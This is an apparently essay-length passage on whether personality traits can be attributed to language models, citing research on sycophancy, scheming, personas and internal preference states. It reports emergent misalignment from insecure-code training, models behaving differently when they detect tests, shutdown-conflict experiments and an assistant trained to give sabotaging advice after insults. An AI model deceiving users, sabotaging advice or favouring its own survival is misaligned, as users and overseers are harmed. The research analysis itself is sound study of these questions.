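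When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, answers to the narrow questions had an average correlation of 0.40 with behavior in the card game, the sycophancy task and the honesty task. The best Big Five traits had correlations of only 0.06 or 0.07. When the researchers put the task in a new conversation, the correlation for sycophancy fell from 0.47 to −0.07, while the correlation for honesty fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. Across all the tasks, only two of the 11 models still showed a reliable positive link.

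For sycophancy, the questionnaire probably influenced the behavior. A model that has just written that it will stick to its opinion still has that sentence in its context when the user disagrees, but not in a new conversation. The models' sycophancy in one kind of conversation didn't correlate with their sycophancy in the other (−0.02), so there was no steady tendency that the questionnaire could have measured.

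In the word-association task, the more firmly a model stated that it would answer without bias, the more stereotyped its associations were, with a correlation of −0.59 in the same conversation and −0.66 in separate ones. Evidently, a score can predict behavior quite well while describing it inaccurately.

But these correlations come from comparing each model with itself. The researchers ran every model under 54 conditions, varying the instructions and the amount of randomness in its replies, and tested whether small differences in its answers matched differences in its behavior. Animal researchers use "trait" to mean a difference between individuals, and a model could be far more sycophantic than its competitors even if its own variation across conditions were mostly noise.

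Contreras made the comparison between models, which is closer to the design of the animal studies. The 25 models wrote 2,500 replies to ordinary prompts. 151 people rated 300 of the replies on the five dimensions, and three language models rated all 2,500. The models' self-ratings had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the people's ratings. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, although with 25 models this could easily be chance. For guardedness it was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded.

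The people and the judge models agreed much better with each other, at 0.51 on average and 0.63 for guardedness. So models do seem to differ in how guarded they are, in a way that outsiders can see, but their descriptions of themselves failed. In chimpanzee research, keepers fill in the form, and the natural counterpart of a keeper is a person who has read many of a model's conversations. These results therefore count heavily against self-report and much less against calling a model guarded.

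However, using language models as judges could bring projection back. The models' self-ratings on responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the judge models' ratings but at only 0.18 with the human raters'. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.04), and Contreras treats it as suggestive. We should expect such a difference if the judges and the models they judge have learned the same ideas about what a good assistant is like. Agreement among several judges wouldn't reveal that they share these ideas with the models.

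Other researchers are more optimistic about questionnaires. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues developed a way to check whether a model's scores are reliable and valid, and to shape those scores with prompts (*Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, 2023; published in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*). Serapio-García says the method can test how well an evaluation predicts real-world behavior (St John's College, Cambridge, *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*). *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) reports that prompts meant to shape personality also change how models perform on tests of ability and safety.

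That effect on behavior is real, but it concerns models under instruction. A prompt that tells a model to be careless may lower both its conscientiousness score and its test results, because the model follows the instruction in both places. This doesn't show that a model's score predicts anything without such a prompt. Instructions also don't always affect both questionnaire answers and behavior. Kocielnik and colleagues gave their models 30 different characters to play. This mostly made the questionnaire answers steadier from one conversation to the next, but it didn't restore the link between those answers and behavior in any model that had lost it.

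### The gaming problem

Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, became convinced that the company's language model LaMDA had feelings, partly because of how it described them. Andrews and the philosopher Jonathan Birch discussed the case in an essay excerpted in YFile (2023), the news site of York University in Canada. They point out that LaMDA's training text was full of information about which descriptions of feelings people find believable. Its developers designed it to write what a person might write, so we should expect believable descriptions from it whether or not it feels anything. They call this a form of gaming, though they don't mean the model intends to deceive anyone.

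If a model without feelings would produce a moving description of its feelings as often as a model with them, say 95 percent of the time, then reading the description shouldn't change anybody's mind about whether the model has any. Built In's *Testing for Sentience in AI* extends the problem to every marker of sentience (the capacity to feel), since a system may show a marker because it is sentient or because it has learned how to persuade us.

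Readers add to the problem because fluent text gives them the impression of a mind behind it. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, coin the term "linguistic pareidolia" for this impression, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. They add that some psychological descriptions of a model may still be correct.

One response is to test models' choices instead of asking about their feelings. According to Scientific American, Birch and his colleagues borrowed a method from research on hermit crabs, in which experimenters recorded how strong an electric shock had to be before a crab abandoned its shell. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) applies the same idea to language models. This is better than relying on a model's self-reports, but it doesn't fully solve the problem, because human writing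 is also full of people who give something up to avoid pain. A model could learn to make the same choices without feeling any pain.

Gaming is less of a problem for attributing traits than for attributing feelings. A description of pain is only evidence of pain, and a model can learn to produce one from its training text without feeling any. But if "agreeable" means a lasting tendency to behave considerately, the word refers to the behavior itself. A model that imitates an agreeable person in every conversation, including difficult ones, therefore has the tendency, wherever it came from.

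Gaming still undermines a model's answers about its own traits, since these are descriptions too, and it affects words that imply a motive or a feeling, such as "considerate" and "anxious". A model may also behave differently when it can detect a test, so good behavior in an obvious test is weak evidence of good behavior elsewhere. Researchers should therefore prefer conversations that look like ordinary use.

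Some philosophers suggest treating everything a model writes as role-play. On this view, "LaMDA is in pain" is acceptable shorthand for the claim that the LaMDA character is in pain within a fiction. This works well for pain, which can stay inside the story, but less well for traits. A character that flatters the user is flattering an actual person, who may act on what it writes.

### The lesson of the apes

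Some researchers have gone further than calling models agreeable and reported that they scheme, meaning that they covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers don't want. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares this research with the attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. People were thrilled, but the researchers hadn't counted how often she produced combinations that made no sense. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded his chimpanzee Nim's sessions, reviewed the videos, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim, much as Clever Hans's questioners had prompted the horse. Nim's 16-sign "sentence" was a jumble of repeated requests for an orange. Terrace's results ended the funding.

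Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in research on scheming. They think it relies too much on striking anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes its results in exaggerated mental terms. In one study, researchers instructed a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. This may show only that models follow instructions. In other studies, a model receives conflicting goals, such as finishing its task and letting someone shut it down, and sometimes chooses the alarming one. Summerfield and colleagues suggest running the same conflict with a harmless story, such as which of two desserts to recommend. If the model wavers just as much over desserts, its wavering over a shutdown isn't evidence of a wish to survive.

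They also distinguish capability (what a system can do) from propensity (what it tends to do). This matches the difference between a faculty and a trait. One conversation in which a model lies skillfully can show that it is able to lie. But to call it deceitful, researchers need to know how often it lies, compared with other models, in situations they didn't design to produce a lie.

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who worked on four of the criticized papers, accepts much of this. He agrees that measuring a propensity requires careful controls, but he thinks they matter less when the aim is to find failures. If a developer claims that its model always follows certain rules, a single counterexample refutes the claim, however contrived the situation.

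Summerfield and colleagues object to mental language by comparing a model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly without wanting to hurt anyone offstage. Hubinger replies that this comparison is a reason to use mental language. If we can understand a model well as playing a character with beliefs and desires, we should describe the character's beliefs and desires. That doesn't commit us to saying that the underlying program has them. The character that matters most is the assistant, since people usually talk to it.

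Hubinger's argument is the stronger one about traits. Playing a gangster tells us nothing about how an actor treats his neighbors, because the actor has a separate life offstage. The assistant has no such life in which its manners could turn out to be a pretense. But Hubinger's reply works only if the assistant's character stays roughly the same across conversations. Summerfield and colleagues are right that a scenario written to elicit villainous behavior can't establish this, and the results on sycophancy suggest that a few earlier lines in a conversation can change how the character behaves.

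### Counting humanlike words

Ibrahim and Cheng measured how common humanlike language has become in research. Their method takes a sentence about a model or system, blanks out the word for it, and uses a small language model to estimate which pronoun would fit the gap:

score = log(probability of "he" or "she" / probability of "it")

A score above zero means the sentence treats the system more like a person than a thing. An abstract counted as anthropomorphic if it contained at least one such sentence. Among nearly 159,000 computer science papers, the share with anthropomorphic abstracts rose from 34 percent in January 2023 to 40 percent in December 2024. For papers on language models, it rose from just over 40 percent to 48 percent.

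This is a measure of style and doesn't distinguish true sentences from false ones. "The model refused the request" may sound human and still be accurate. Like Kennedy, though, Ibrahim and Cheng are more interested in the assumptions behind the words. They identify five, including that humanlike methods are best for training models and that tests designed for people are the right way to measure models.

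The assumption closest to trait research is that humanlike behavior in a model should be interpreted in human terms. If we call a model sycophantic, we may try to correct it as we would a person, for example by prompting it to be independent and stand up for itself. Ibrahim and Cheng prefer to examine the training data and how later training changes the model's replies. They also warn against treating deceptive replies to particular prompts as evidence of a deceptive trait.

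That warning is sound, and the way to act on it is to repeat the test in other contexts. It is less clear that humanlike vocabulary holds research back. Ibrahim and Cheng list promising alternatives to humanlike methods, such as letting a model reason in its internal numbers instead of in sentences, but researchers developed these while the vocabulary was spreading. They also concede that anthropomorphic thinking has been useful, since it helped inspire chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning step by step. They want to stop such thinking from crowding out other approaches, not to eliminate it.

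### Goats in Age of Empires II

Adrian de Wynter, a researcher at Microsoft and the University of York, raises a more radical objection in *If LLMs Have Human-Like Attributes, Then So Does Age of Empires II* (2026). De Wynter built a perceptron, the simplest kind of neural network, inside the 1999 strategy game. Goats carry the signals, with grass standing for 0 and bridges for 1 (Gault, 2026, *If AI Is Sentient Then So Is ‘Age of Empires II’*). The perceptron learned to compute "and", which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. De Wynter also proved that the game can in principle carry out any computation, so with enough space and time it could run a full language model.

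A language model running on goats would give the same replies to the same prompts as one in a chat window, yet nobody would think that the goats were anxious or moral. De Wynter concludes that the humanlike qualities people see in a model depend partly on how it is presented, so researchers must state exactly what they are measuring.

The best answer to this comes from a reader commenting on Language Log's *Annals of Anthropomorphism* (2026), who argues that if a program is conscious, it shouldn't matter how a computer runs it or how slowly. Our reaction to the goats would then reflect something about us rather than about the program. People might also find it hard to believe that a brain thinks if they could see only its individual cells.

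The answer is stronger for traits than for consciousness. De Wynter accepts that the replies could stay the same when the model moves to the goats. If a trait is a tendency to reply in certain ways, it stays the same too. A sycophantic model would still agree with users who are wrong. The perceptron that de Wynter actually built can't reply to anyone, so it isn't evidence for or against sycophancy.

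De Wynter also argues that experiments on humanlike attributes can't succeed if researchers start by assuming that models have them or that they don't. According to Summarised Essays' *If LLMs Have Human-Like Attributes, Then So Does Age of Empires II* (2026), de Wynter reasons that a positive result is circular, because the assumption was built into the experiment, and that a negative result is uninformative, because either the hypothesis or the experiment could be at fault. De Wynter told Gault that 57 percent of 315 recent papers began by assuming humanlike traits.

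This would be a serious fault in a study that could produce only one result. But a researcher can adopt a hypothesis to see what it predicts without assuming it is true, as Horowitz did with guilt in dogs. A negative result can also be informative. When Big Five scores mostly failed to predict behavior, Han, Kocielnik and their colleagues tried narrower questions and separate conversations to find out why. Negative results can raise the same doubt in any science, and researchers usually address it this way, by changing one thing at a time.

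De Wynter's alternative is a "null assumption", under which researchers measure what a model does without treating it as evidence for or against a humanlike attribute. This closely resembles Tinbergen's agnosticism about animals, and it suits trait research fairly well. A researcher could report that a model changed its answer in 40 of 100 conversations after the user disagreed, and that most other models did so in 10. "Sycophantic" would be a reasonable shorthand for that difference, as long as nobody took it to mean the model wants to be liked.

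## Applying the arguments for attribution to language models

De Waal's case for treating apes as similar to us by default starts from a common ancestor, which language models don't share with us. If a gorilla and a person both comfort a hurt child, he can argue that they probably inherited the same motive, because different motives would require a change in at least one of the two lineages. A chatbot that comforts somebody has no evolutionary lineage, so there are no such changes to count. An essay in the magazine Asterisk points out that language models share less evolutionary heritage with us than bees and octopuses do.

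Models also lack the other similarities that make the argument plausible for apes. Apes have roughly the same senses as we do, and the same basic plan of body and nervous system. When a chimpanzee screams and runs, we can look for the hormones and brain activity that accompany fear in people. A model that writes "I'm terrified" has no hormones or heartbeat to check.

None of this proves that models work differently from us. Bird intelligence surprised ornithologists because birds have no neocortex, but other regions of the bird brain turned out to perform the same functions. Still, because models don't share our ancestry, we need some other reason to expect them to resemble us internally.

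### Resemblance by copying

People who expect language models to resemble humans usually appeal to training instead. A language model, unlike an animal, has learned from an enormous number of novels, letters, arguments and advice columns. That explains why its replies look human, but not what produces them. A parrot may copy a bad-tempered man's swearing without acquiring his temper.

For learned resemblance to tell us about causes, all of the following would have to be true:

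1. People's traits leave patterns in their writing that carry over from one subject to another. An irritable man is short with the waiter, the tax office and his sister.
2. A network that learns to predict such writing represents the irritability itself, as an internal state that affects many different sentences, instead of learning thousands of unrelated habits of phrasing.
3. The same state also shapes what the network writes as an assistant, and not only how it continues a story about somebody irritable.

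If so, calling an assistant irritable would identify a cause of its replies that plays roughly the role irritability plays in a person. The similarity might well end there, and we would have learned nothing about whether anything feels irritated.

Few people would deny that traits show up in writing, but claims about the networks that produce it need evidence. Ordinary conversations can't provide much, because a network with one state for irritability might write the same replies as a network with thousands of separate habits. Researchers can tell the two apart by changing one habit to see whether others change with it, or by examining the network's internal workings.

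### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that networks do learn from human writing in roughly this way. They wrote it for the research blog of Anthropic, which makes Claude, and credit the general idea to earlier writers.

In the first stage of training, the network only learns to predict text. In one example, a story has Linda ask her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. To continue the story plausibly, the network has to keep track of what each of them wants and knows. After training on a vast number of documents, it can produce a huge number of personas, including real people, fictional characters and fictional robots.

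A network at this stage can already serve as a crude assistant. Someone gives it the transcript of a conversation between a user and an "Assistant", and it writes the Assistant's next line. In one early version, researchers put 14 sample conversations at the top in which the Assistant was helpful.

According to the persona selection model, post-training, the further training that turns this network into a finished assistant, mainly refines the network's picture of the Assistant's character. Each reply that developers reinforce works like evidence about that character, shifting the network toward the sort of character who would give that reply. The Assistant's traits then largely determine how the finished assistant behaves.

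The Assistant is therefore a different kind of thing from the network that produces its lines, much as a character differs from an author. Marks and colleagues, like Hubinger, would rather attribute beliefs and goals to the character than to the network, and they think this makes as much sense as attributing them to Linda and David.

They recommend reasoning about the Assistant as we would about a person, partly because the network has to represent the character's psychology to generate its responses. If we know what that representation contains, we can predict what the Assistant will do in situations nobody has tried.

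They also think it helps developers predict the effects of training. A child praised for bullying learns to be a bully, but one praised for playing a bully in the school play learns to act. Suppose a developer wants the Assistant to keep its instructions secret. If training rewards the Assistant for saying that it has no instructions, the network may learn to represent it as a liar, and the Assistant may then lie in other situations. Rewarding it for saying "I can't share that" avoids the problem.

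Marks and colleagues discuss several kinds of evidence that complicate their view. Models have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, one Claude model agreed in its private reasoning, answered "No", and then corrected itself. Strings of gibberish can make some models comply with harmful requests. Hardly any human character behaves like this. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network is trying to portray a humanlike Assistant but doing it badly, like an actor given contradictory stage directions or a drunk author.

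Strange behavior may only show that the network is clumsy. But if humanlike behavior supports the view and strange behavior doesn't count against it, it's hard to see what would. Clumsiness is a more believable explanation when the network clearly lacks the ability in question. It explains miscounted letters better than it explains a wrong answer to 3 + 5 when the network had just answered that question correctly.

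### From insecure code to malice

A better test is to change one narrow habit and see what else changes. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, did this with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. They trained it further on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws, then asked it questions unrelated to programming.

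On a selected set of questions, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time. It said, for example, that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers to these questions.

Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, such as for educational purposes. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intention behind the code matters, not just the code.

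If the network had learned only separate habits, there would be no obvious reason for flawed code to affect its opinions about enslaving humans. The persona selection model explains the effect by what the code suggests about its writer, who is probably malicious if they secretly planted the flaws in a stranger's program but only being helpful if they wrote them on request.

Under this explanation, implicit personality theory, or assumptions about which traits go together, could affect a language model's behavior as well as people's ratings of it. A keeper who wrongly believes that curious animals are playful distorts the ratings without changing the animals. But if a network has learned from stories in which sneaky people are usually cruel, making its Assistant sneaky may also make it cruel. These learned associations could shape the Assistant's behavior whether or not they are true of people.

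But the change was partial, since about four in five answers were not misaligned. Misaligned answers were more common when the researchers asked for replies in a code-like format, so the new tendency depended partly on the setting.

Another experiment shows that a broad change in behavior needn't come from a humanlike inference about character. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made a model misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. That model could become misaligned too, although no human reader would see signs of bad character in the remaining numbers.

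### A preference inside the network

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for an internal state behind a model's choices. They repeatedly had Google's Gemma-3-27B choose between two tasks, then used its choices to calculate a score for how strongly it favored each task.

While a network reads a task, its internal state at any point is a long list of numbers, *x*. Gilg and colleagues looked for a list of weights, *w*, and a constant, *b*, that would recover the scores:

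predicted score = *w* · *x* + *b*

This means multiplying each number by its weight, then adding up the results and the constant. They fitted the weights on 4,000 tasks and tested them on other tasks. The predictions correlated with the actual scores at about 0.87.

To test whether this state affects choices, they altered it while the network was choosing between two tasks. They added a multiple of the weights to the network's internal state for one task and subtracted it for the other. The network's chance of choosing a given task ranged from about 1 percent to about 99 percent, depending on which task received the addition. Adding and subtracting a random direction instead had no effect.

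The researchers also instructed the model to play an evil character. Its internal score was 4.52 points higher for harmless tasks than for harmful ones when it acted as the ordinary Assistant, but 1.15 points higher for harmful tasks when it played the evil character. A separate program that saw only the text did not show this reversal, so the score probably reflects what the current character favors and not just what the tasks are about.

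This is fairly good evidence that one internal state can shape both the Assistant's choices and those of other characters. But the sharing is only partial. Weights fitted to the Assistant's choices predicted the evil character's preferences with a correlation of 0.24, and Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of a fixed set of preferences underlying all the characters. "Gemma prefers harmless tasks" is therefore a claim about Gemma's Assistant, and may be false of other characters Gemma plays.

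Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, investigated when such states first appear. They searched published copies of OLMo-3-7B saved during training for directions in the model's internal numbers that correspond to being evil, sycophantic, impolite or humorous. The first usable directions came from a copy saved after only 0.22 percent of the initial training. Adding these early directions to the finished assistant still changed its behavior, so post-training had not built those traits from nothing.

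Marks and colleagues compare this kind of reuse to the vertebrate forelimb, which evolution has adapted for different purposes. The comparison allows a version of de Waal's argument to apply within a single network. The Assistant and a villain in a story both come from the same initial training, so if both become cruel, it's reasonable to suspect that the same internal state is responsible. But this argument only supports inferences from one character to another, not from either character to a human being.

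Researchers have also looked for an overall structure among the characters. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes an experiment by Lu and colleagues, who had three models play 275 roles and averaged each model's internal numbers for each role. In Gemma, four dimensions accounted for 70 percent of the variation between roles, while in another model, it took 19. The main dimension separated roles such as teacher and librarian from roles such as ghost and demon. This resembles factor analysis of keepers' ratings, except that the numbers come from the network's own processing. But it describes how a network portrays roles on request, not how much its treatment of users varies from day to day.

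### Later tests

*Story Imprinting* (2026) tested whether an assistant would pick up a preference that its training stories implied but never stated. Researchers trained the model Kimi-K2.6 on 4,000 stories about human helpers. In one version, the helpers' body language suggested that they disliked spreadsheets, though they never said so and gave good advice about them. After training on these stories, the Assistant chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional support task 16 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent after neutral stories and 66 percent after stories whose helpers seemed to enjoy spreadsheets. Its preference for logic puzzles shifted in the same direction.

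This is hard to explain as copied phrasing, and it suggests that a network can transfer a disposition from a human character to the Assistant. But the researchers think their results complicate the persona selection model, because the stories were about other people and gave no direct evidence of what the Assistant is like. In other experiments, helpful characters started talking about bees whenever somebody told them not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. The Assistant took up the helpful characters' habit in about 50 percent of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10 percent. Ordinary writing doesn't connect helpfulness with bees, so the Assistant seems to acquire traits from characters that resemble it, whether or not the traits make psychological sense together.

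The distinction between author and character is also less clear than the comparison suggests. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which the user was about to flip a coin. The user would ask for a probability calculation on heads and a program for poisoning a city's water on tails. When the network continued the user's message, it wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. The Assistant's preferences seemed to affect the outcome of the flip even though the network was writing the user's words.

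Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, repeated the test on other models with 400 variations, switching the order of the tasks and which side of the coin went with each. The models treated the coin as roughly fair before post-training, but most leaned toward the harmless task afterward. In one small model, further training on bad financial advice reversed the preference, even though that training adjusted only the assistant's replies, not the user's messages.

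Nguyen offers two interpretations of the results. The Assistant's traits may leak into everything the network writes, or post-training may have given the network preferences of its own. Both interpretations fit the results, so we can't always assume that a trait belongs to the character alone.

G. and Lindsey (2026) give another reason for doubt in *From Simulation to Enaction*. They measured how uncertain models were about each next piece of text. Fully trained assistants were three to four times less uncertain when continuing their own writing than when continuing other text, and the effect was strongest when they wrote as the default Assistant. The network is apparently more closely tied to the Assistant than to the other characters it can play. G. and Lindsey describe this as a shift from simulating a character toward enacting one.

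The online essay *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that persona theory is an incomplete account of current and future AI behaviour. Marks and colleagues accept that it may be. They think much more post-training could create goals that belong to no persona, but they didn't find that their view had become a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. Anyone who relies on the theory therefore has to keep checking whether it holds for new models.

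### Judging models by human standards

De Waal worried about people who refuse to see what animals have in common with us. People can also make the mistake of recognizing an ability in a language model only when it looks human. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes two forms of this bias.

One of them, which they call auxiliary oversight, is the assumption that a model that fails a test must lack the ability the test was meant to measure, when something else may have caused the failure. For example, researchers might show a model "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" and ask which is better English. A wrong answer suggests that the model doesn't know the grammar. But Hu and Frank also measured the probability that models assigned to each sentence, and found that this direct method often gave better results. Some models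 could evidently follow the rule without being able to answer questions about it.

The other form, mechanistic chauvinism, is the assumption that a model can't have an ability if it works differently from a person. Millière and Rathkopf say that a network can add if it has learned a general method that works on new numbers, even if no human uses that method. A network that had only memorized a table of sums couldn't add, because it would fail on any sum missing from the table.

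The philosopher Cameron Buckner adds that people often compare models with an idealized human instead of with real people. Millière and Rathkopf discuss one such case, a study in which people handled complicated nested sentences better than language models did. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as the people or better.

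These arguments are about abilities and only partly carry over to traits. Auxiliary oversight does apply to questionnaires, since describing one's own agreeableness is a separate skill from being agreeable. But a trait, unlike an ability, can't exist without being shown in behavior. A model that could be patient but is nearly always curt is not patient. Its curtness can be attributed to an outside factor, such as a strict limit on reply length, only if the model becomes patient when that factor is removed.

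Mechanistic chauvinism is also a mistake when applied to traits that summarize behavior. A model may be patient only because nothing in it gets tired, but its replies are still patient. The mechanism does matter for predicting when the patience will end. A tired teacher may snap in the late afternoon, while a model might become less patient after a very long conversation at any hour. The mechanism also matters for words like "considerate", which imply a motive, so it isn't chauvinistic to ask what produces a model's considerate replies when checking whether the model is considerate.

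Buckner's point applies to language models almost unchanged. People's broad traits are poor guides to their single actions, so inconsistent behavior alone doesn't show that models have no real traits. A fair comparison would put people and models through the same situations. If models' behavior still changed much more than people's from one situation to the next, that would be a finding about models rather than a result of overestimating people's consistency.

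Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers can start by looking for human abilities in models but shouldn't treat those abilities as requirements. This answers the objection that humans are the only available standard because models learned everything from us. Researchers studying traits can therefore begin with "agreeable" and "anxious", as long as they are prepared to find that a model's behavior groups into different traits than a human's does.

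### Critical anthropomorphism for a model

Burghardt asked researchers to learn about a snake's senses and way of life before imagining themselves in its place. A language model's counterpart to natural history is its training history, which includes the text it learned from and the replies its developers rewarded. Its surroundings are the prompt and the rest of the conversation. In place of physiology, it has internal numbers, which researchers can usually measure and alter far more easily than a snake's brain.

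Knowing how an animal or a model works can help researchers correct a bad test. According to Asterisk, researchers once thought gibbons couldn't use tools, because they ignored tools lying on the ground. Gibbons live in trees, and their hands are poorly suited to picking things up from a flat surface. When researchers hung the tools from a branch, the gibbons used them. Similarly, GPT-3 often failed mathematical word problems until people added "Let's think step by step" to the question. The model could work through the steps only in its reply, which people may overlook because they can think silently before they speak.

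Knowing how a language model works can correct a bad guess about its character. Unless the product stores memories, a model that is insulted in one conversation has no trace of the insult in the next, so it would be a mistake to expect the model to still be sore, as a person might be an hour later.

Anyone who attributes a trait to a model should also say what has the trait. It might be the network, a character the network plays, or a single conversation. Beckmann and Butlin consider similar candidates when they ask where a model's mind would be, if it has one. The question is easier for traits, because we can ask what has to stay the same for the behavior to continue.

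### Is the assistant vindictive?

Suppose a user asks an assistant about a kitchen circuit breaker that keeps tripping, and the assistant gives careful advice. The user then insults the assistant, and in its next reply it recommends bypassing the breaker, which would disable a safety device. The user concludes that the assistant is vindictive.

So far, the user has evidence from only one conversation. The modest version of the claim is that this conversation became dangerous after an insult. The bad advice might have been a random mistake.

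The next step is to find out how the model was made. In another experiment in *Story Imprinting*, for example, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories about people giving advice. In 100 of them, a helpful character gave subtly harmful advice after an insult, while remaining friendly. This training makes vindictiveness a reasonable hypothesis about the Assistant, the character that the network has learned to play.

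Knowledge of training also suggests a rival explanation. Assistants often give way to users, and an insult can look like a rejection of the advice, so the assistant might abandon good advice just to please the user. The researchers saw this in some conversations with Kimi-K2.6 when it hadn't been trained on any stories about sabotage.

If the Assistant is vindictive, it should give harmful advice after insults in new conversations, on subjects that the stories never covered, and remain helpful to polite users. The rival explanation is that the Assistant only wants to please. To test this, we could have the user accept the advice and insult the Assistant about something else, such as its spelling. A vindictive Assistant would then have a reason to change its advice, while one that only wants to please would not.

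The researchers ran 720 conversations with rude users and 720 with polite ones, using 12 situations that didn't appear in the stories. The Assistant gave harmful advice in 16 percent of the rude conversations and in none of the polite ones. A counterpart trained on stories without sabotage did so in only 0.9 percent of the rude conversations. The first Assistant had become more vindictive than its counterpart, and trait words are meant for this kind of comparison.

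The model still gave safe advice to about five out of six rude users, so "vindictive" describes a raised risk of unsafe advice, not the model's usual behavior. The word can apply even though the trait appears only after an insult, since vindictive people are also often pleasant until somebody crosses them. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona by how a speaker consistently responds to situations, and doesn't require the same behavior in all of them.

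The results so far concern the Assistant as this network plays it. To find out whether the trait belongs to the network as a whole, we could instruct it to play other characters and insult those too. If only helpful characters retaliate, the trait belongs to that type of character. The experiment with bees and crows suggests this is likely. When the researchers instructed the model to be dismissive, it mostly switched from the helpful characters' habit to the dismissive characters' habit.

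If every character retaliates, the network's defaults are the better explanation. These defaults can be strong. *ANIMASK* (2026) compared the decisions models made as characters in simulated stories with those the same models made without a character description. The two conflicted at only about a quarter of decision points. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) similarly found that a skeptical character and a warm one, running on the same model, gave the same core advice and differed mostly in what they added.

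Researchers could then look inside the network for a state that appears after insults. If suppressing that state stopped the sabotage without affecting ordinary advice, they would have identified a cause without having to count acts of revenge. The mechanism would be in the network, but the trait would still belong to the Assistant, just as aggression is a trait of a chimpanzee rather than of its glands.

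They would also need to check what carries over within a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin studied a conversation in which a model had drifted into describing itself as a "ghost in the machine". They left the transcript unchanged but altered the internal numbers the network had stored while writing its earlier replies. Asked ten times who it was, the unaltered version always gave the ghost answer, while the altered version always called itself a language model. A conversation can therefore hold a state that other conversations with the same assistant lack. If the sabotage continued for the rest of a conversation after a single insult, but never appeared in a new conversation without an insult, the grudge would belong to the conversation and the readiness to form grudges would belong to the Assistant.

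A language model can have a trait that none of its characters has. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob honestly says he doesn't know, and Alice never answers those questions, so neither character is deceptive. But the system reliably misleads its users, and someone who studied only the characters would miss that.
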